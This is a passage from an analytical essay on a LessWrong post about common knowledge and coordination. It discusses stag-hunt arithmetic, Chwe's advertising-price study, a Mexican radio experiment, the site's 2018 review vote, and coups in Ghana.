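Pace's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it requires only the weaker claim that people's instincts suit groups much smaller than a country, and even 520 people is far fewer than a country's population. Dunbar's figure is for personal relationships, which people have to maintain by keeping in touch. It doesn't limit how many people can share common knowledge. For example, 50,000 strangers in a stadium can all see the same goal and see one another seeing it.

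### Why each extra person matters

An example by Duncan Sabien, another writer on LessWrong, gives a better reason to think that scale matters. Raymond Arnold quoted it in "The Schelling Choice is 'Rabbit', not 'Stag'", which he posted there in June 2019. (A Schelling choice is the one people make when they can't confer, because each expects the others to make it.)

Five hunters each choose between stag and rabbit. Hunting stag costs a hunter 5, and the party catches a stag worth 50 only if all five take part. Hunting rabbit costs 1 and brings in a rabbit worth 3. The hunters share everything equally, including the rabbits, whereas in the standard stag hunt a hunter keeps his own hare. Each hunter's net payoffs are:

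| What the other four do | You hunt stag | You hunt rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| All hunt stag | +5 | −0.4 |
| Three hunt stag, one hunts rabbit | −4.4 | +0.2 |
| All hunt rabbit | −2.6 | +2 |

If all four others hunt stag, joining them leaves you better off by 5.4. If even one of them doesn't, joining leaves you worse off by 4.6, however many rabbits the others catch. If q is the probability that all four join, stag is the better choice when 5.4q is greater than 4.6(1 − q), which means q is above 46 per cent. If the others decide independently and each joins with probability r, then q = r⁴, so r has to be above about 82 per cent.

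If there were 100 others and the threshold stayed at 46 per cent, each of them would have to be over 99 per cent reliable. (This extension is not part of Sabien's example.) If each were only 82 per cent reliable, the chance that all 100 would turn up would be a few in a billion. A doubt about each person that hardly matters in a party of five therefore makes failure almost certain in a group that size.

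Sabien's sharing rule may make the stag hunt look easier than it is. Arnold later noted that in real life, people who hunt rabbit mostly keep what they catch. If so, hunting rabbit yields +2 whatever the others do, the threshold rises to 70 per cent, and each of the four others must be about 91 per cent reliable.

However, the calculation assumes that a single absence makes the whole activity fail. One of Arnold's readers complained that people treat this nightmare scenario as the normal case, even though the benefits of a joint activity often grow with the number who take part. In the dictator's town, 300 marchers out of 1,000 were enough. If each person independently had a 40 per cent chance of marching, about 400 would come, and the chance of getting fewer than 300 would be negligible, because individual surprises tend to cancel out in a large group.

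The calculation also assumes that people decide independently. Suppose instead that every hunter comes if he hears a horn and stays at home if he doesn't. If they can all hear it, the chance that everyone comes is the chance that the horn sounds, whether there are four others or 100. A public event is valuable because it links people's decisions, so coordinating a crowd may mainly require producing a signal that everyone can hear.

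### The price of a shared audience

Advertisers pay for publicity that can create common knowledge, and Chwe's study of what they pay is the only quantitative support in Pace's essay. Chwe calls a product "social" if people are more likely to buy it when others buy it too. Beer is an example, because you may want to serve your guests a brand you expect them to like. If common knowledge helps sell such products, their makers should pay extra to advertise on popular programmes, whose viewers know that many others are watching.

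He examined 119 brands that advertised on the three main American television networks in October 1988, February 1989 and July 1989. He classed a brand as social if people typically consume it with others outside their household. He also counted computers as social, because buyers need compatible machines. This gave him 18 social brands: 13 beers, two makes of computer, a wine, a pizza chain and the US Army. The other 101 included cereals, deodorants and batteries.

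The social brands paid an average of $10.20 per thousand households reached, and the others paid $5.40. Much of this gap came from differences in their audiences. After Chwe adjusted for the month, viewers' age, sex, income and region, and the share of households each campaign reached, the social brands still paid $1.17 more per thousand households, or about 20 per cent.

Chwe calls his classification "fairly ad hoc" and says his sample is neither random nor representative. Many of the social brands are beers, so his result may only reflect what advertisers will pay to reach beer drinkers. Camera brands, which he did not class as social, paid $10.70. He also points out that publicity can help a product without any coordination. Someone buying a padlock doesn't much care whether other people buy the same brand, but does want thieves to think it is tough.

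Pace illustrates the finding with the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. Chwe's price data don't cover January 1989, when that year's game was played, but Chwe also counted the commercials shown at the Super Bowl from 1989 to 2000: 86 for beer, 71 for soft drinks, and only two each for batteries and breakfast cereals. The journalist Tim Noah argued that Super Bowl slots were a waste of money, because a mix of other slots could reach up to 60 per cent more adults aged 18 to 49 for the same price. Nyhan (2005) replied, citing Chwe, that Noah had ignored what Super Bowl viewers know about one another.

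All this suggests that a shared audience is valuable, but not that it is costly to create. A network spends nothing extra to make viewers realise that millions of others are watching. It can charge more because few programmes have such an audience. The premium Chwe found is also tiny, about a tenth of a cent per household, and it bought only the knowledge that other people had seen a beer advert, which is much less than knowing that they will face the police with you.

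### When people already share a channel

If much of the effort lies in gathering an audience, sending that audience one more message should take little extra effort. In 2013, the political scientist Eric Arias ran a relevant experiment in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. Working with UNESCO, he used a 57-minute audio soap opera that challenged violence against women. The loudspeaker on the town hall broadcast it one Saturday evening, but hills kept the sound from reaching part of the town. There, Arias's team gave randomly chosen households the programme on CD to hear at home, and took care not to let them know that others were hearing it. In the part within earshot, the team invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria.

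Over the next few days, the team surveyed 340 people. The CD had no detectable effect compared with no programme. People from the households invited to the cafeteria scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the CD group on an index of attitudes and actions, and were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. Only about a quarter of the invited households went, though others heard the broadcast from home. The loudspeaker without an invitation also shifted people's beliefs about the community, but the evidence that it changed their own attitudes and actions was weaker. But the invited group also became more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, perhaps because everyone now knew how common it was.

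Hills determined who could hear the loudspeaker, so access was not randomly assigned, and other differences between the two parts of town may explain some of the result. The two parts did look similar on the household characteristics that Arias checked. People at the cafeteria may also have discussed the programme afterwards. Still, the public version seems to have worked better, and it was probably cheaper to deliver, since one broadcast reached everyone in earshot while the CDs had to be delivered door to door. The researchers in Kyrgyzstan added a level of knowledge even more cheaply, by telling women that others were hearing the figure too.

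Mass media can also change behaviour without common knowledge. In *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen gave radios to 1,600 women in Burkina Faso who previously had no access to mass media. Where the local station ran a family planning campaign, having a radio raised contraception use by 16 per cent because women learned more about contraception, though their views on gender roles didn't change. In areas without the campaign, having a radio lowered contraception use by 14 per cent and reinforced traditional gender norms. So a channel that makes it easy to spread one norm may also make it easy to spread the opposite norm.

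A single message can become common knowledge with little effort if people already share a channel and know that others pay attention to it. A town can learn from one broadcast, for example, that its people reject violence. Pace's claim that common knowledge is costly to create is strongest for groups that have no such channel, and for those that want to hold a lot in common, as a religion does. Teaching everyone a whole moral code takes many Sundays.

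### Whether indignation is wasted

Because common knowledge is hard to create among many people, Pace thinks that indignation at large coordination failures is almost always misguided. His example is Simplicio, a character in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Simplicio is exasperated by failures such as one in American health care that kills a few dozen newborn babies a year. As Pace describes him, Simplicio believes that people could easily elect good politicians if they coordinated, and he infers that they must be stupid or evil because they don't, without noticing how hard it would be to coordinate them.

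In a small group, indignation can change someone's behaviour. If a friend is late for calls because she keeps misusing her calendar app, your irritation gives her a reason to try harder. An electorate won't notice your irritation. Pace says that 99 per cent of indignation in the modern world is "wasted motion", though he offers no evidence for the figure. He recommends thinking about incentives and the flow of information instead.

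Arnold gives similar advice, based on Sabien's hunt. One of the hunters, Elliott, has reserves of only 5. If he hunts stag and one of the others goes after rabbit, he is left with 0.6, which is too little even for a rabbit hunt, so he has good reason to be cautious, and anger won't change that. Arnold accepts that anger helps people notice problems, but thinks that people angry at others for not cooperating often mistake a reasonable choice for a bad one. He suggests assuming that people will choose rabbit, finding out how they see the situation, and sometimes asking for commitments first and going ahead only if enough people commit. One of his readers suggested that the richer hunters could insure the poorer ones against a failed hunt, which would change Elliott's incentives as well as his information.

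Neither writer gives enough weight to indignation that people express together. One person fuming at the news achieves nothing, but 300 people fuming in the square may be the public event that the dictator's town lacked. Pace's argument works better against private anger and blaming individuals than against protest.

One of Pace's readers objected that people may disagree about the payoffs or be wrong about them. Suppose a hunter thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that the forest contains a stag. Even if everyone joins, the hunt is worth 0.6 × 10 − 5 = 1 to that hunter, while five rabbits would bring each of them 2. No assurance about the others should make this hunter want the stag hunt. Arnold's main example from his own life turned out to be a similar case. Annoyed that a discussion at work was meandering, he took out his laptop and mostly stopped paying attention. A colleague later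 explained that he needed such conversations to reach decisions he could commit to. They wanted different things from the meeting, so common knowledge would not have solved the problem, and Arnold later agreed that the example wasn't a stag hunt.

Another reader objected that Pace's example of voters who can't unite behind a good politician depends on the voting rule. Suppose 60 voters out of 100 prefer a newcomer to both established candidates, A and B, and half of the 60 have A as their second choice and half have B. If each voter can choose only one candidate, the 60 may all fear wasting their votes and settle for A or B. To switch, they need confidence that the others will switch too. If voters can instead mark as many candidates as they like, each of the 60 can safely mark both the newcomer and their second choice. If the remaining 40 divide equally between A and B, the newcomer wins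 with 60 marks to 50 each, and nobody has to know how anyone else plans to vote.

Even with better voting methods, whether to mark a second choice depends on how you expect others to vote, so the reader's claim that these methods need no coordination at all goes too far. Changing the voting rule would also take a large coordinated effort, but voters would have to make it only once instead of at every election. A new rule is the kind of structural solution that Pace recommends instead of indignation.

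## How the essay was received and used

LessWrong's editors added the essay to the posts they recommend to all readers. In the winter of 2019–20, the site's users voted on 75 posts in a review of the best writing from 2018, and the essay came fifth. The site published the results in early 2020 as *2018 Review*, where the essay ranked second among posts that weren't about AI, behind Yudkowsky's "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization".

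Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted. Each had 500 points to spend, and a strong vote cost disproportionately more than a weak one. The organisers admitted two technical mistakes. For half the voting period they listed the least-nominated posts first, which brought those posts 15 to 30 per cent more voters, and they also gave people some negative votes for free. They still thought the ranking was good to within about ten places, and that the posts at the very top would have ended up there anyway. (Pace was on the site's staff, which may have helped him, though authors couldn't vote for their own posts.)

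### What readers valued

One reader had linked to the essay more often than to any other post. It changed their view of common knowledge from an accident or a feature of the environment to something with specific costs and trade-offs.

Another reader had met the concept before, but mostly in treatments that assumed more mathematics or game theory than they knew. Pace's essay was the first to show them exactly how it worked, and it later helped them understand *Inadequate Equilibria* and stag hunts. They also found it ironic that the community might not have common knowledge of common knowledge. A third reader compared writing without such shared terms to explaining your ideas about AI without using any concept invented after 1900.

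These readers said the essay was useful to them, but none of them tested whether coordination requires common knowledge. Demski's later post criticizing the concept has been less popular, with 52 points from readers' votes on LessWrong's index page for the subject, compared with 237 for Pace's essay.

The main complaint was about length. One reader thought the part on institutions such as the news, academic research and start-ups might not be "entirely pulling its weight", and suggested telling people in a hurry to read the dictator example and skip the rest. Pace thanked them for how they put it, but said he had no time to consider a serious edit. The complaint is fair in that the institutional examples have the least evidence behind them. But they also make up much of Pace's case that common knowledge is costly, which the first reader had found new. Without them, the essay would have been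 little more than a good introduction to Chwe.

### The book and an outside reader

In 2020, LessWrong printed the best posts from the review as *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of five small books. Pace's essay is the second piece in the third book, *Coordination*. That book opens with a line that Pace also quotes, from *Inadequate Equilibria*, which describes moving from bad equilibria to better ones as the whole point of having a civilisation.

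The computer scientist William Gasarch, who was not a regular on the forum, reviewed the set in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (2022), grading every essay as excellent, good or "meh". *Coordination* was his favourite volume, with six essays marked excellent, and he listed Pace's among its highlights. He wrote that the key to the prisoner's dilemma is that the parties can't talk to each other, and that the essay is about how enough people in the real world can talk to each other to avoid the dilemma.

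This is the confusion Pace had set out to remove. Talking can solve a coordination problem, but it doesn't by itself solve a prisoner's dilemma, though it can help if the players will meet again or can agree on penalties. Gasarch had limited himself to a sentence or two per essay, but his summary leaves out the coordination game altogether. The sentence remained in the review after Pace proofread it.

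The order of the essay may partly explain the confusion. Pace begins with the prisoner's dilemma and goes through disarmament, military budgets, doping and taxes before he reaches the game he cares about, which he then presents in a table with the same letters. Other readers besides Gasarch got stuck at the start. One read the payoffs in the first table as years in prison, which made mutual cooperation (3 each) look worse than mutual defection (1 each). Another argued that society does best when both prisoners confess, because the jailer counts too.

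Gasarch also complained that the forum's writers have their own language, and he compiled a long list of terms he had to look up or ask about. The list doesn't include "common knowledge." Readers can tell that "Hansonian death trap" needs explaining, but because "common knowledge" is an everyday phrase, they can easily miss that the writer means something stricter.

### The annual review as a public event

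The staff who ran the vote were applying Pace's idea to their own site. Their first stated aim in *2018 Review* was to create common knowledge of how the community felt about posts and topics. Ordinary upvotes couldn't do this well. The staff explained when they announced the project that some posts get many upvotes because everyone agrees they are true, and others because they contain an exciting hypothesis.

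The organizers had planned to have people vote separately on whether each post was useful and whether it was sound. The published results give each post only a single score, so it is unclear whether voters believed Pace's claims or just found them useful. Pace's essay received at least one negative vote, as did all but one of the other posts.

Readers of the results could see that other people were reading them too, so the figures had a good chance of becoming common knowledge among those readers. But the figures described the opinions of only 59 people, or 14 per cent of those eligible, and the typical post had votes from only 17. If the organisers had picked 17 of the 430 eligible voters at random and found them evenly split on a post, the share of all 430 who liked it could still plausibly have been anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. The actual voters chose themselves, which makes them a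 worse guide than a random sample. Publicity could make both their votes and their small number common knowledge, but it couldn't make the voters more representative.

One user thought turnout for the review was poor given how heavily the staff had promoted it, even emailing inactive members, and asked what failure would have looked like. A staff member said the review had demanded a lot from the team and the community, and wanted to consider that before committing to another.

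The vote also did little to establish "common knowledge" as a term that writers could use without explanation. Writers would need to know that their readers had learned the term, and a high ranking shows only that some people admired an essay about it. In Pace's example, physicists could stop explaining the basics only once they had textbooks. One of the organisers compared the review's book to an academic journal, which nobody expects everyone to have read, and Yudkowsky's collected essays, known as "the Sequences", to a textbook. When a reader of Pace's essay asked how LessWrong could produce common knowledge and "not just a flood of ideas", someone answered, "Read the Sequences." Gasarch, who had never heard of the Sequences, eventually found out that newcomers should start with them, and was sorry he had started with the review's book.

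The review more plausibly solved a different coordination problem. A careful assessment of a two-year-old post is hardly worth writing if nobody else is thinking about the post, but if everyone looks back at the same time of year, people will read each assessment. The first review drew 207 nominations, and 39 users wrote 120 reviews. Many authors revised their posts in response. Coordinating this effort required only a date that people could expect others to observe, and it would have worked about as well if nobody had counted the votes. LessWrong later held more reviews.

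### Links and borrowed ideas

Pace had wanted an essay that people could link to, and later forum posts mostly use it that way. Pace's own *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) is about a student who had tried to copy GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had declined to release in full. The post mentions common knowledge once, in an aside explaining that Pace had collected the background in one place so that commenters would know what the others had seen.

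The post is about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take a risky step alone, whoever most underestimates the danger is likely to take it. The student announced a plan to release the copy, asked for objections, and decided against it after a month of argument. (The copy turned out to be weaker than the small version that OpenAI had already released.) The student came to think that researchers needed a norm of not punishing anyone who delays a release for safety, because careers can depend on publishing first. Pace didn't apply his own distinction here, but he could have. If a researcher gains by publishing while rivals wait, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and it isn't enough for everyone to know that everyone is worried, but the student's norm would help because it changes the payoffs.

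Two other pieces mention the essay even more briefly. A December 2024 review of *Planecrash*, a very long novel that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes an imaginary world where the "standard rationalist takes" on coordination and common knowledge are themselves common knowledge. If a tyrant took over there, people would wait for an obvious moment, such as a solar eclipse, and revolt together. They also practise overthrowing the government every year. Because they settled the signal in advance, a censor couldn't stop them by closing newspapers. In *10 Types of LessWrong Post* (2025), Pace lists his essay under "concept handles", posts that give readers a hook for an idea. He adds that such a post can succeed even if people forget 90 per cent of it, which is one answer to the complaint about length.

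By 2024, at least one writer on the forum had called the concept standard, as Arnold had hoped it would become. Pace shares the credit with other writers. His bus example and advertising data come from Chwe, and the index page also refers readers to Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander. One early reader said the blog Melting Asphalt had already covered much of the same material. Outside the forum, *Power and Common Knowledge* (2021) refers readers to a LessWrong post on the subject, probably Pace's, but takes its main questions from the philosopher Michel Foucault. It argues that a ruler can shape what people expect of one another either by controlling public broadcasts or by giving everyone the same experiences.

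Steven Pinker's book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* has since brought the concept of common knowledge to a much larger audience. Dennis Duncan reviewed the book for the New York Times in *The Naked Truth* (2025). Pace himself contributed the contrast between the two games and the emphasis on cost, but the later LessWrong posts make little use of either.

### The danger of being seen to agree

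Two of those posts describe a different cost from the one Pace had in mind. *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* (2019) imagines a group that wants its members to share accurate beliefs but depends on grants from an emperor. Members who notice that the emperor's new clothes don't exist may prefer not to make this common knowledge even among themselves, because it could leak out while they are applying for money. The group must therefore decide how much money it will give up before it starts to fudge the truth. Each time it fudges, its shared beliefs become less accurate, and it has to use those beliefs to make the next decision. The post concludes that such a group will tend to end up either telling the whole truth or doing anything short of outright lying.

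Readers objected that real institutions hold intermediate positions. American law, for example, protects free speech with many exceptions, and tradition keeps those exceptions roughly fixed. The argument about slipping comes from Alexander, and the post takes little from Pace beyond the term.

Richard Ngo's *Power Lies Trembling* (2025) adds much to Pace's account of dictators. Ngo draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who spent a year in Ghana interviewing people from both sides of its many coups. Singh found that officers care more about which side will win than about which side they prefer. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. An officer who doesn't believe the broadcast may still fall in line, because he expects others to believe it. The announcement spreads an expectation rather than knowledge in the strict sense, since it is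 false when the plotters make it and comes true only if enough people act on it.

In 1978, nearly all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong. They were few enough to fit in a room, but meeting without him would have looked suspicious. Then Acheampong sent one general a letter criticising the military command, and the general used it as a pretext to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup. Pace says that common knowledge becomes harder to create as a group grows, but for these officers it was hard because of who might be watching.

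Pace's theory fits a coup better than it fits the march in Hong Kong. An officer on the losing side of a coup may be shot, so he has a strong reason to join whichever side he expects the others to join. Ngo admits that Singh offers few predictions that anyone could check in advance, and doesn't think Singh has disproved the rival theories, in which popularity or military force decides the outcome. Ngo bases his argument on the work of Singh and the economist Timur Kuran, and it doesn't depend on Pace's essay.

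Kuran's work helps to show when a joint public statement would be useful. Ngo quotes his account of a 1970s study in which 18 per cent of white Americans favoured segregation, but 47 per cent believed that most white Americans did. If fear of standing alone keeps people quiet in such a case, a declaration with many signatures can correct the mistake and let each reader see that others have read it too. A declaration with few signatures could instead confirm the mistake, much as the women in Kyrgyzstan stayed away from meetings after hearing that support was low. Organisers can reduce that risk by keeping the names private until enough people have signed. But if the signatories are promising to give up something that each would rather keep, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and more signatures alone won't give any of them a reason to keep the promise.
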